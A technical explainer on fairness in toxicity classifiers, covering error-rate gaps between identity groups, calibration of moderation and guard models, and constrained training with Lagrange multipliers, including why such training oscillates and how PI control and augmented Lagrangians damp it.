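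A larger sample gives better evidence of a real problem. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, also trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments. They used a version with about 448,000 comments and eight identity groups from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, and kept 30% of the comments for testing, more than six times as many as Surana used. In the worst group, the calibration error was 0.119 on a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. Multicalibration, which adjusts scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, reduced it to 0.025. Chance is unlikely to explain 0.119 in a test set of this size. But Jin and colleagues give no figure for all comments together, so the model may have been poorly calibrated for everyone, not just one group.

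The training run adds uncertainty that bootstrapping the test set does not capture. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained more than a dozen language models to detect toxic text and found that changing only the random starting point could make fairness vary even more than accuracy.

### False flags and misses

Surana's error gaps combine wrong flags with misses, so they do not show whether error-rate balance holds. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured wrong flags and misses separately on Civil Comments. They compared BERT, an older language model they trained for the task, with Qwen3-4B, a newer one they only asked whether each comment was hate speech. For race and gender, the table gives the difference between two groups in percentage points. For religion, which has three groups, it gives the sum of each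 group's distance from the average rate.

| Groups mentioned | BERT, FPR | BERT, FNR | Qwen3-4B, FPR | Qwen3-4B, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white people | 0.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| Women and men | 0.03 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Christians, Muslims and Jewish people | 5.8 | 30.9 | 21.1 | 5.2 |

BERT's gaps were mostly in misses. For religion, Qwen3-4B instead had a small gap in misses and a large one in wrong flags. An auditor who checked only one of the two error rates could therefore wrongly conclude that one of the models treated religions fairly.

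Wang and colleagues compared the identity groups only with each other, so the small FPR gaps for BERT do not show whether it treated comments about identities like other comments. In Surana's results, the standard model's error rates for comments mentioning Black and white people were only about three points apart, but both were at least 16 points above the background.

None of the remedies that Wang and colleagues tried helped on every measure. When they trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped, the FNR gap fell from 30.9 to 24.1 for religion but rose from 10.0 to 18.5 for race.

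The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested in 2024 also had large gaps. Half the test posts about each group were hateful and half were harmless, so differing base rates in the tests cannot explain the gaps. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. When the researchers swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences, those with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than those with "straight".

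Error rates can differ even more between datasets than between groups, so a rate measured on one kind of abuse is a poor guide to the rate on another. On Civil Comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments and missed 20.9% of toxic ones. On ToxiGen, it wrongly flagged 1.2% but missed 75.4%.

### Language models as moderators

Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dedicated moderation models from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. Most of the models have since been superseded. They combined 55 hateful phrases with 125 groups and various calls to action to make 958,500 sentences. Every group appeared in the same sentences, so any difference between groups in a system's average scores came only from the group's name.

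The systems disagreed widely. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation model. For hateful sentences about Christians, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, and for those about "woke people" from 0.42 to 0.94. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. Across all systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those about race 0.79, while those about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.50.

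How much of this is error is debatable. Many platforms' hate-speech rules cover race and sexual orientation but not animal rights activism, so a lower score for abuse of activists may follow the rules correctly. Some apparent false positives are debatable too. Mistral's moderation model gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count such sentences as harmless, but many moderators would remove praise for the Klan. Positive sentences without slurs averaged below 0.02 in most systems and about 0.1 in Mistral's moderation model and Perspective.

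The systems' scores differed even more for sentences containing slurs. When a sentence used a slur against Black people but was otherwise complimentary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation model scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Relying on Claude's scores would remove many reclaimed uses, while relying on OpenAI's could leave up an insult presented as a compliment. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that they are extending the study by comparing the systems with human judgments.

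A classification can depend on the apparent author of a text as well as its target. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to text and found that this sometimes reversed language models' classification of it as hateful or not. The rate of reversals differed between ethnicities, and larger models were more robust.

Calibration has received less attention in these newer systems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that screen chatbot prompts and responses. Average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and its actual accuracy, ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Several models had at least 90% confidence in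 most of their verdicts, far more than their accuracy justified.

Even WildGuard, the best model for prompts, was inconsistently calibrated, with an ECE of 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another. Liu and colleagues did not break their results down by identity group, so their results don't show whether a guard model's confidence is more misleading for some groups than for others.

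## How is a classifier trained to equalise error rates, and what happens to its calibration?

Reweighting and Group DRO change how much each comment counts in the loss, but neither lets a developer specify how large a gap in error rates is acceptable. In constrained training, the developer sets a tolerance for these gaps, and the training algorithm searches for the model with the lowest loss among those that stay within it. Gencoglu trained his cyberbullying detectors this way.

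### Limits on each group's error rates

Standard training minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all posts of −ln(s) for a harmful post with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one. A harmful post adds 0.22 to the sum if it scores 0.8 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Gradient descent takes a small batch of posts and calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights (the numbers that determine its scores) would affect the loss on that batch. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

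Gencoglu kept this loss but set two conditions for every group g:

|FNR of g − overall FNR| < FNR tolerance

|FPR of g − overall FPR| < FPR tolerance

For tweets in five languages, his tolerances were 15 percentage points for the FNR and 10 for the FPR. The classifier in the invented example would fail because group B's FNR is 50%, which is 19.6 points above the overall FNR of 30.4%. It would meet the FPR tolerance, since both groups are within about four points of the overall FPR of 6.0%. Each language is compared with the overall rate, so two languages on opposite sides of it could differ in FNR by almost 30 points and still pass.

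With N groups there are 2N conditions, or ten for the five languages. Training has more trouble settling as conditions multiply, so Gencoglu limited only the highest and lowest group rates:

highest group FNR − overall FNR < FNR tolerance

overall FNR − lowest group FNR < FNR tolerance

Two more conditions do the same for the FPR. If the highest and lowest rates are both close enough to the overall rate, every rate between them is too. These four conditions therefore allow the same models as the original ten, and four would be enough even for a hundred languages.

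Other developers cap an error rate instead of comparing it between groups. TensorFlow's tutorial limits the false positive rate to 2% for comments containing words about sexuality, and a longer version, notebook.community's *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, sets the same cap for four topics. Neither cap restricts how many toxic comments the model misses.

Such limits are hard to check during training when groups are small. Only 1.3% of the tutorial's comments contain words about sexuality, so a batch of 128 has fewer than two of them on average, about one of which is harmless. An FPR measured on one comment is either 0% or 100%. The tutorial therefore measures the constraint on a second stream of batches, drawn only from comments that mention one of the four topics. Given the dataset's proportions, each of these batches has roughly eight harmless comments about sexuality, so one wrong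 flag still moves the measured rate by about 12 percentage points, which is large compared with the 2% cap.

### Why training needs a surrogate

Suppose a harmless post scores 0.53 and the threshold is 0.5. If a small change in the weights lowers the score to 0.52, the post is still flagged and the FPR stays the same. The FPR changes only when a harmless post crosses the threshold, and then it jumps, by 1/600 in group A. Plotted against any weight, the FPR looks like a staircase. Its gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

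A surrogate replaces the count of harmless posts flagged, which changes only in jumps, with a quantity that changes gradually as the scores change. One option is to add up the scores of harmless posts, which gives the generalised FPR described earlier. Lowering a score from 0.53 to 0.52 then counts as progress. Another option is the hinge, which uses the network's raw output z, positive for flagged posts and negative for the rest. Each harmless post adds 1 + z to the total, or nothing if z is below −1. This total is never lower than the count it replaces, but a single confident mistake with z = 3 adds four to it.

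A model can satisfy a limit on the surrogate and still violate the same limit on the real rate. In the invented example, the two groups' FNRs differ by 30 points, but their generalised FNRs differ by 21. A developer who allowed a gap of 25 points and checked only the surrogate would accept the classifier.

### A game between weights and multipliers

The usual way to enforce a constraint is to add it to the loss with a Lagrange multiplier. The sum is called the Lagrangian:

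loss + multiplier 1 × violation 1 + multiplier 2 × violation 2 + …

A violation is the gap minus the tolerance, so it is negative when the model meets the constraint. After each batch, the algorithm moves the weights to lower this sum and the multipliers to raise it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write the multiplier's update as

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × violation,

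with zero as the minimum. Group B's FNR is 19.6 points above the overall rate and the tolerance is 15, so the violation is 0.046. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.023 per batch, and the constraint has more and more influence on the weights. If the distance falls to 12 points, the violation becomes −0.03 and the multiplier shrinks by 0.015 per batch, which lets training concentrate on the loss again.

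Mathematicians treat this as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the weights, the other chooses the multipliers, and whatever one gains, the other loses. If the loss and the constraints are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the game has a point where neither player can improve, and that point solves the constrained problem. A neural network's loss is not convex, so such a point may not exist.

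Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the weights need a surrogate. To update a multiplier, the algorithm only has to measure the violation, and it can do that by counting real mistakes. Their proxy-Lagrangian therefore uses two different functions. The weights are chosen to minimise

λ₀ × loss + λ₁ × surrogate violation 1 + λ₂ × surrogate violation 2 + …

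and the multipliers to maximise

λ₁ × true violation 1 + λ₂ × true violation 2 + …

The λs cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the model violates a constraint, the second function rises when weight moves from the loss (λ₀) to that constraint. If the model meets every constraint with room to spare, all the true violations are negative, and the function is highest when all the weight is on the loss. The surrogate determines which way to adjust the model's parameters, and the real error rates determine how much each constraint matters.

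This method sets up a non-zero-sum game, as Cotter and colleagues say, because the players optimise different functions. Gencoglu, who used the method, describes it as a zero-sum game. No efficient way is known to find an equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game in general, so Cotter and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that, averaged over training, no single fixed set of model weights would have done much better, and neither would any rule for swapping multipliers, such as always putting constraint 1's weight on constraint 2 instead.

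The result is a random mixture of models saved during training. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so five models would be enough for Gencoglu's four constraints. A site using this mixture would pick one of the five at random for each post, so it might flag a post that it would leave up another time. Gencoglu instead kept a single model, from the pass through the data with the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on held-out posts. The F1 score doesn't measure whether the model meets the constraints.

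Cotter and colleagues tested their method on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They required recall in each of four groups to be at least 95% of overall recall. The table gives results on new data for the two groups that fell below that level without constraints.

| Training | Error rate | Women's recall, as a share of overall recall | Black people's recall, as a share of overall recall |
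|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both weights and multipliers | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for weights, true rates for multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Training with the surrogate in both places overshot the target and produced more mistakes. The proxy-Lagrangian came within a point of the target without losing accuracy. However, these were linear models, which are much easier to train than neural networks. For neural networks, Cotter and colleagues recommend ordinary gradient descent and acknowledge that it has no guarantee.

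Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found that there is still no widely accepted method for constrained training of deep networks, and no algorithm with guarantees in the general case. Instead of using error counts, they limit the gap between groups' average losses, which has a usable gradient but does not ensure equal error rates. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) report in *Cooper* that TFCO, the library behind the TensorFlow tutorial, is no longer actively maintained. Their own library makes the proxy-Lagrangian available in PyTorch, the framework most researchers now use.

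### Two alternatives to constraints

Prost, Qian and colleagues at Google developed MinDiff in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness* (2019). It adds a penalty with a fixed weight to the loss for differences between the groups' scores on harmless posts. The penalty, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares posts in pairs. The similarity of two scores x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/0.01), which is 1 for identical scores and nearly 0 for scores of 0.1 and 0.8. The penalty is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between groups. It is zero only if the two distributions match, and is 0.011 for the harmless posts in the invented example. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) explains that a developer can equalise both error rates by adding the same penalty for harmful posts. If the groups' distributions match for both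 kinds of post, their error rates are equal at every threshold. But the developer chooses the penalty's weight, not the size of the gap, so reaching a particular gap can take several training runs, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. In one of Google's production classifiers, the protected group's FPR was 5.22 times the majority's with an earlier version of the penalty based on correlation, and still 2.82 times with this one.

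*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves training unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group afterwards. This is usually enough to equalise one of the two error rates. Equalising both may require flagging some posts at random, because there may be no pair of thresholds that gives the groups the same FPR and FNR. In the invented example, the way to equalise both with the fewest total mistakes is to flag a random 65% of the posts scoring 0.8 in group A, and all the posts scoring 0.8 plus a random 4% of those scoring 0.1 in group B. Both groups then have an FPR of 6.5% and an FNR of 48%. Total mistakes rise from 220 to 308, and recall in group A falls from 80% to 52%. The site also has to know each post's group when it decides whether to flag it, which is easy for languages and hard for authors' dialects. A model trained under constraints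 needs this information only during training.

Constrained training changes a classifier's scores, while group thresholds leave them as they were. This is a clear advantage of group thresholds, because scores that were already calibrated stay calibrated.

### Why the ordinary loss favours calibration

Of the 300 posts in group A that score 0.8, 240 are harmful. The average cross-entropy for all 300 is 0.500. It would be 0.526 if the model scored them all 0.7, and 0.545 if it scored them all 0.9. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the share of posts that are harmful. The same holds for any set of posts that the model can tell apart from the rest, so if the text reveals the group, reducing the loss tends to make the scores calibrated within each group.

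Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They compare a model's loss with that of the best possible score, one that makes full use of both the text and the group. The difference is the excess loss. If the loss is squared error, the average distance between a score and the true share of harmful posts in the group is at most

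4 × √(excess loss).

A similar bound holds for cross-entropy. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the average distance is at most 0.04. For a single group with a fraction p of the posts, the bound is 2 × √(excess loss/p). At the same excess loss, the distance for a group with 1% of the posts could be as large as 0.20. The bound is therefore weak for identity groups as small as those in Surana's data, most of which made up less than 3% of the comments.

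The excess loss is small only if there are enough training examples, the model is flexible enough and the group can be inferred from the text. The last condition generally holds when posts are grouped by language or by the people they mention. It can fail for a reclaimed slur if nothing in the post indicates who wrote it.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the best possible score does not have equal error rates. They measure imbalance as the distance between a group's average score and the overall average, taken separately for harmful and harmless posts and then averaged over all posts. For the best possible score, this is at least

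unexplained share × average base-rate distance.

The unexplained share is the share of the variation in the labels that the text and the group cannot predict, and the base-rate distance is how far a group's base rate lies from the overall one. If no model could improve on the scores in the invented example, the unexplained share would be 0.55 and the average base-rate distance 0.078. Their product is 0.043, which is equal to the imbalance in the table. A better model could reduce the imbalance only if the text contained more information about harm than these scores use.

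In experiments with logistic regression on census data, the scores were close to calibrated by gender and race, even when the model was given neither. With more training examples, differences between groups in what a score meant shrank, but the imbalance did not. Liu and colleagues did not test text classifiers, and Jin and colleagues measured large calibration errors on Civil Comments after ordinary training.

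Constraints on error rates therefore conflict with the loss during training, because the loss moves scores towards calibration while the constraints move them towards balance. If the model already meets the constraints, the multipliers fall to zero and the constraints have no effect. Otherwise, successful training ends where any further reduction in the loss would break a constraint.

### What the impossibility theorem implies for training

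Gencoglu's warning that very small tolerances may keep training from converging does not follow from the theorem. (He also describes calibration as outcomes being independent of group attributes, which leaves out the essential condition "given the score".)

None of Gencoglu's constraints involves calibration. A constant predictor satisfies all of them, as it does equalised odds, so they never contradict each other, however small the tolerances are and however much the base rates differ. (Their surrogate versions can be stricter and may have no solution.) The theorem would rule out a solution only if the developer also required calibration, which may be what Gencoglu had in mind when he warned against enforcing several kinds of fairness at once.

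The theorem shows that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated if its average scores are balanced, meaning that harmful posts get the same average score in each group and so do harmless posts. MinDiff trains a model towards this balance when the developer applies it to both harmful and harmless posts. The theorem describes the finished model and does not predict whether training will achieve the balance.

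Gencoglu's constraints apply to flags at a single threshold, so a classifier can satisfy them and still be calibrated within groups. In the example with random thresholds, both groups had an FPR of 6.5% and an FNR of 48%. If the posts flagged there are now given scores of 0.80 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and the others 0.20 and 0.10, the scores match the shares of harmful posts and are therefore calibrated within groups. A threshold of 0.5 then produces the same flags and equal error rates. Precision still differs, at 80% in group A and 63% in group B, as Chouldechova's equation requires.

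Training is unlikely to find this solution, because another has a lower loss. The model could produce the same flags by lowering 105 of group A's posts from 0.8 to just under 0.5, raising 31 of group B's from 0.1 to just over 0.5 and leaving every other score alone. That would add about 32 to the total cross-entropy of the 1,800 posts, compared with about 135 for the calibrated version. But about 80% of the lowered posts and 10% of the raised posts are harmful, so their new scores of about 0.5 are badly miscalibrated.

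Both the tolerances and the base rates affect how much the constraints distort a model. The table gives a rough guide for the four datasets that Gencoglu used. It shows how far the most extreme group's FPR would be from the overall rate, calculated with Chouldechova's equation for a classifier with a precision of 0.70 and an FNR of 25% in every group.

| Dataset and groups | Most extreme group (its base rate, overall base rate) | Distance from overall FPR, in points | Gencoglu's FPR tolerance, in points |
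|---|---|---|---|
| News comments, by gender mentioned | Men (15.0%, 11.4%) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tweets, by language | Spanish (39.7%, 24.6%) | 10.7 | 10 |
| Wikipedia comments, by date | 2015–2016 (19.3%, 20.8%) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Posts on Gab, by basis of the hate | Race (53.7%, 8.0%) | 34.5 | 15 |

For the news comments, a classifier with equal precision would already meet the FPR limit, so differing base rates would not cause the constraint to distort it. For tweets, the Spanish FPR would have to fall by less than a percentage point. For Gab posts, however, the FPR for posts about race would have to fall by almost 20 points relative to the overall rate. To achieve that, the model would have to become much more accurate on these posts, miss more of the hateful ones or wrongly flag more posts of other kinds.

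## Why can the training loss oscillate instead of settling?

Constrained training can keep oscillating for three reasons, even when some model would satisfy every constraint. The game between weights and multipliers may have no stable outcome, or training may circle around one without reaching it. A batch may contain too few posts from a small group to measure that group's error rates. A limit on the worst-performing group also applies to a different group whenever another becomes the worst.

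### A game without an equilibrium

Cotter and colleagues constructed a simple problem with no equilibrium, so at least one player can always gain by changing its weights or multipliers. The model has two weights, which can take any values within a rectangle, and three linear constraints restrict the allowed values to a triangle. The loss is strictly concave, so its graph looks like a dome. Adding the linear constraints, however large their multipliers, only tilts the dome, so the lowest point is always at a corner of the rectangle. All four corners lie outside the triangle, so whichever one the weight player chooses, the multiplier player gains by raising a multiplier. A best allowed point exists, but the weight player can always do better by moving away from it.

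The same thing can happen with one weight, w, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the loss is 1 − w² and the constraint is that w must not exceed 0.5. The best allowed model has w = 0.5 and a loss of 0.75. The Lagrangian is

1 − w² + multiplier × (w − 0.5).

If the multiplier is below 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at w = 1, which violates the constraint, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 1, the lowest point moves to w = 0, which is well within the limit, so the multiplier falls again. A player who always picks the lowest point therefore jumps back and forth between 0 and 1. Even when the multiplier is exactly 1, the player doesn't pick the solution, w = 0.5, because the Lagrangian peaks there at 0.75 and is only 0.5 at either end.

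A random mixture solves this problem. A site that used w = 0 for half its posts and w = 1 for the other half would meet the limit on average, with an average loss of 0.5. This mixture uses two models for one constraint, which fits Cotter and colleagues' general limit of m + 1 models for m constraints. To find such a mixture, Cotter and colleagues save models during training, measure each one's loss and violations, and use linear programming to choose the probabilities that give the lowest average loss within the limits. On their census task, they saved 100 models, and the resulting mixture used three of them. Its error rate was 14.2%, compared with 14.4% for an equal mixture of all 100.

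However, the individual models may break the limits. One might miss too much abuse in Spanish and another too little. If a site cannot accept random decisions, Cotter and colleagues suggest averaging the models or taking a vote among them, but they offer no guarantee for the result.

### Circling around a solution

Training can also fail to reach an equilibrium that does exist. The simplest example is

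f = multiplier × weight.

This is the Lagrangian for a model with one weight, a loss that is always zero and a constraint that the weight must equal zero. The multiplier can be negative because the constraint is an equality. At the solution, the weight and the multiplier are both zero.

Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the multiplier at 0. At each step, the algorithm lowers the weight by 0.1 times the multiplier and raises the multiplier by 0.1 times the weight, using the old values for both. After one step, the weight is still 1 and the multiplier is 0.1. After two, they are 0.99 and 0.2. The distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step, so after 100 steps it is 1.64 times what it was. The path spirals outward, making one turn about every 63 steps. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*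 (2021), this kind of game diverges at any step size with simultaneous updates.

If the players take turns, so that each responds to the other's latest move, the distance to the solution in this example stays within about 3% of its starting value. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the path stays bounded but does not converge. However, the average of all the points visited does approach the solution, which helps explain why a mixture of saved models can work when the latest model does not.

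In real training, the loss also affects the weights and can dampen the circling. But the multiplier can still overshoot, because it is a running total of past violations. At the rates in the earlier example, if group B's FNR were 4.6 points over the limit for 100 batches and then fell to three points below it, the multiplier would take about 150 batches to return to zero. Meanwhile, it would keep pushing down an FNR that already met the limit, leaving the loss higher than necessary.

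*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) reports this overshoot in an image classifier limited to using at most 30% of the parameters in each layer. With ordinary multiplier updates, the layers ended up between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and the model lost accuracy as a result.

### Damping the multipliers

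Smaller multiplier steps reduce overshoot, but the model then violates the constraint for longer. Sohrabi and colleagues instead borrow the proportional-integral (PI) controller from engineering, which also takes account of whether the violation is growing or shrinking:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × violation + κ × (violation − previous violation).

If a violation has just fallen from 0.10 to 0.046 and the step size and κ are both 0.5, the usual term adds 0.023 to the multiplier and the new one subtracts 0.027. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before the model meets the limit. Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying over part of the previous step, instead raises the multiplier more when the violation is shrinking, and so can worsen the oscillation.

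In the image classifier, the controller kept every layer within two points of the limit and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%.

The table shows how the choice of κ affects the multiplier × weight example, with steps of 0.1 and the players taking turns. The figures follow from the update rules.

| κ | What happens | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circles forever | None |
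| 1 | Spirals inwards | −5.1% |
| 1.9 | Approaches without oscillating | −10.0% |
| 5 | Approaches slowly | −2.0% |
| 10 | Approaches more slowly still | −1.0% |

An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for equality constraints, this method and dual optimistic ascent update the weights identically if their settings and starting points match. For limits such as a maximum gap in error rates, the updates differ, but the methods can settle at the same solutions.

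The augmented Lagrangian can also create an equilibrium where none existed. In the problem with the loss 1 − w², setting the multiplier to 1 and adding the penalty 2 × (w − 0.5)² turns the Lagrangian into w² − w + 1, whose minimum is at w = 0.5, the best allowed model. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the downward curve of the loss, and developers generally cannot calculate how large in advance. A penalty that is much too large slows training, as in the last rows of the table.

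Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's convergence guarantee holds only near a solution and for smooth functions, so it covers surrogates but not error counts. The equivalence also requires one weight update for every multiplier update. They recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself if the weights are updated many times between multiplier updates.

In *FairALM*, Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020) tested an augmented Lagrangian method on four pairs of activities in photographs, such as cooking and driving, with error rates constrained to be equal for men and women. The method eliminated the measured gap for all four pairs, while the proxy-Lagrangian left gaps of up to 26 points. But its error rate was higher than the proxy-Lagrangian's on three of the pairs, including shaving and moisturising, where it was 20.0% against 12.4%. The test sets may have been very small. All the error rates for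 cooking and driving are consistent with a test set of 84 pictures. If that was its size, the two methods' error rates on that pair, 3.6% and 2.4%, differ by one picture.

### Error rates measured on one tweet or none

Damping does not help if the measured violations are mostly noise. Gencoglu trained on batches of 128 tweets. Portuguese tweets make up 1.8% of his data and 20.3% of them are hateful, so a batch contains 0.47 hateful Portuguese tweets on average. About 63% of batches contain none, and in those batches the FNR for Portuguese is undefined. This calculation assumes random batches and error rates measured separately in each batch, as Gencoglu describes.

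| Language | Hateful tweets in an average batch | Batches with no hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | Almost 0% |
| Spanish | 2.3 | 9% |
| Italian | 1.3 | 26% |
| Polish | 1.2 | 31% |
| Portuguese | 0.5 | 63% |

Only about 17% of batches contain hateful tweets in all five languages. Another problem is that 29% of batches have exactly one hateful Portuguese tweet, so the measured Portuguese FNR is either 0% or 100%. If the overall FNR is 30%, the gap is 30 or 70 points, and the batch violates Gencoglu's 15-point limit whether or not the model classifies that tweet correctly.

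Very small tolerances make this worse. For Wikipedia comments, Gencoglu allowed a gap of half a percentage point between recent comments and the whole dataset. An average batch has 1.5 harmful recent comments, so its FNR for them will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%, and hardly ever within half a point of the overall rate. Almost every batch in which the rate is defined would violate the constraint, even if the model treated old and new comments identically.

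Errors from noisy batches average out in ordinary training, but they bias the highest group rate upward. Suppose a model misses 30% of hateful tweets in every language, and a batch has one hateful tweet in each of the four smaller languages. The model has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of missing at least one of them, which makes the highest group FNR 100%. Over many such batches, the measured highest rate therefore averages far above 30%, and the multiplier keeps rising although the true gap is zero.

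*Dr. FERMI* (2023) points out that simply calculating a fairness measure on each batch gives a biased estimate, and that training with it does not converge. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) avoids the bias by rewriting its fairness penalty so that random batches give the right gradient on average. It proves that the method converges for any batch size, even one. The method's advantage over others was especially large with small batches and many groups. However, it penalises unfairness instead of enforcing a chosen limit on each error rate.

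### Larger samples and slower updates

A developer can reduce the noise by measuring violations less often but on more posts. Gencoglu's training set contains about 275 hateful Portuguese tweets. If the FNR is 30%, measuring it on all of them gives a standard error of about three points, which is small enough for a 15-point tolerance. But the multipliers would then change only once per pass through the data, or 75 times in his training run instead of about 44,000.

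Sohrabi and colleagues used this schedule on census data. Their constraints required a classifier to predict a high income equally often for ten groups defined by race and gender. Adding the constraints reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%, with or without the controller, but no further. They suspect that the weight updates, which still used small batches, pulled the constraints in conflicting directions.

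The controller raised training accuracy from 89% to 92.4%, but only when the violations were smoothed over time. Without smoothing, the κ term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable. The equivalence with the augmented Lagrangian does not apply to this experiment because the weights were updated many times between multiplier updates.

Larger batches are another option, but they would need about 2,700 posts each to include an average of ten hateful Portuguese tweets. Stratified sampling works with smaller batches because it draws a fixed number of posts from each group. However, including ten hateful Portuguese tweets in every batch of 128 would mean using each of the 275 about 21 times per pass. The model might then memorise them, which would lower the training FNR but leave the FNR on new tweets high.

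Stratification also helps if a model must meet the limit in each batch separately. When every batch has the same number of posts from each group, a group's overall rate is the plain average of its batch rates. A gap of at most five points in every batch therefore guarantees a gap of at most five points overall. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a network layer that enforces fairness batch by batch. It replaces hard predictions with expected values, which makes the constraints convex. Small batches can still restrict the model too much, because the groups' posts in a batch may differ by chance in ways that justify different average scores.

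### A limit with a moving target

Because Gencoglu limited only the highest and lowest group rates, a single multiplier applies to whichever language is worst at the time.

Suppose the overall FNR is 30%, so no language may reach 45%. Polish is at 46% and Portuguese at 42%. An update lowers the Polish rate by five points but raises the Portuguese rate by five, to 47%. The constraint now acts on Portuguese, and the next update returns both languages to where they started. A change of two points would have left both at 44%, within the limit. Smaller steps would help here, but a multiplier that has grown large because of Polish applies at full strength to Portuguese as soon as Portuguese becomes the worse of the two. With small batches, chance often decides which language looks worst, so the constraint can switch languages even when the true rates do not change.

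Researchers have seen similar instability in methods that reweight groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. The paper introduced the version of Group DRO that adjusts weights gradually. In experiments on the COMPAS data, *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) found that group weights oscillated whenever the groups' losses fluctuated, and that smoothing the updates prevented this. However, smoothing also slows the response when a different group really has become the worst. Giving each language its own multipliers also avoids the sudden change of target, but brings back the ten constraints that Gencoglu wanted to avoid.

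### How the remedies performed on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared several remedies on American Community Survey data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one experiment, they used records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005. They drew equal numbers from each group to estimate the constraint.

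They tested four algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) works as described above.
- SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps the weights close to a running average of their past values.
- The switching subgradient method lowers the loss while the measured violation is small enough, and otherwise works only on the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to choose a direction, using batches of random size.

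The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs, measured on new data. The last column shows how far the two groups' error rates were from their mean, averaged over both kinds of error.

| Training | Error rate | Distance of group error rates from their mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% ± 1.9 | 15.5 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed fairness penalty | 21.1% ± 1.9 | 14.1 ± 2.8 |
| ALM | 24.4% ± 0.7 | 11.4 ± 1.4 |
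| SSL-ALM | 22.3% ± 1.3 | 10.8 ± 1.8 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% ± 2.0 | 16.8 ± 3.6 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% ± 2.0 | 12.3 ± 5.9 |

SSL-ALM offered the best compromise, reducing the distance by almost a third while raising the error rate by 1.4 points. Stochastic Ghost varied most from run to run. One likely reason is that, to remove bias from its estimates, it divides a correction by the probability of the batch size it drew, so an unusually large batch can produce a very large step.

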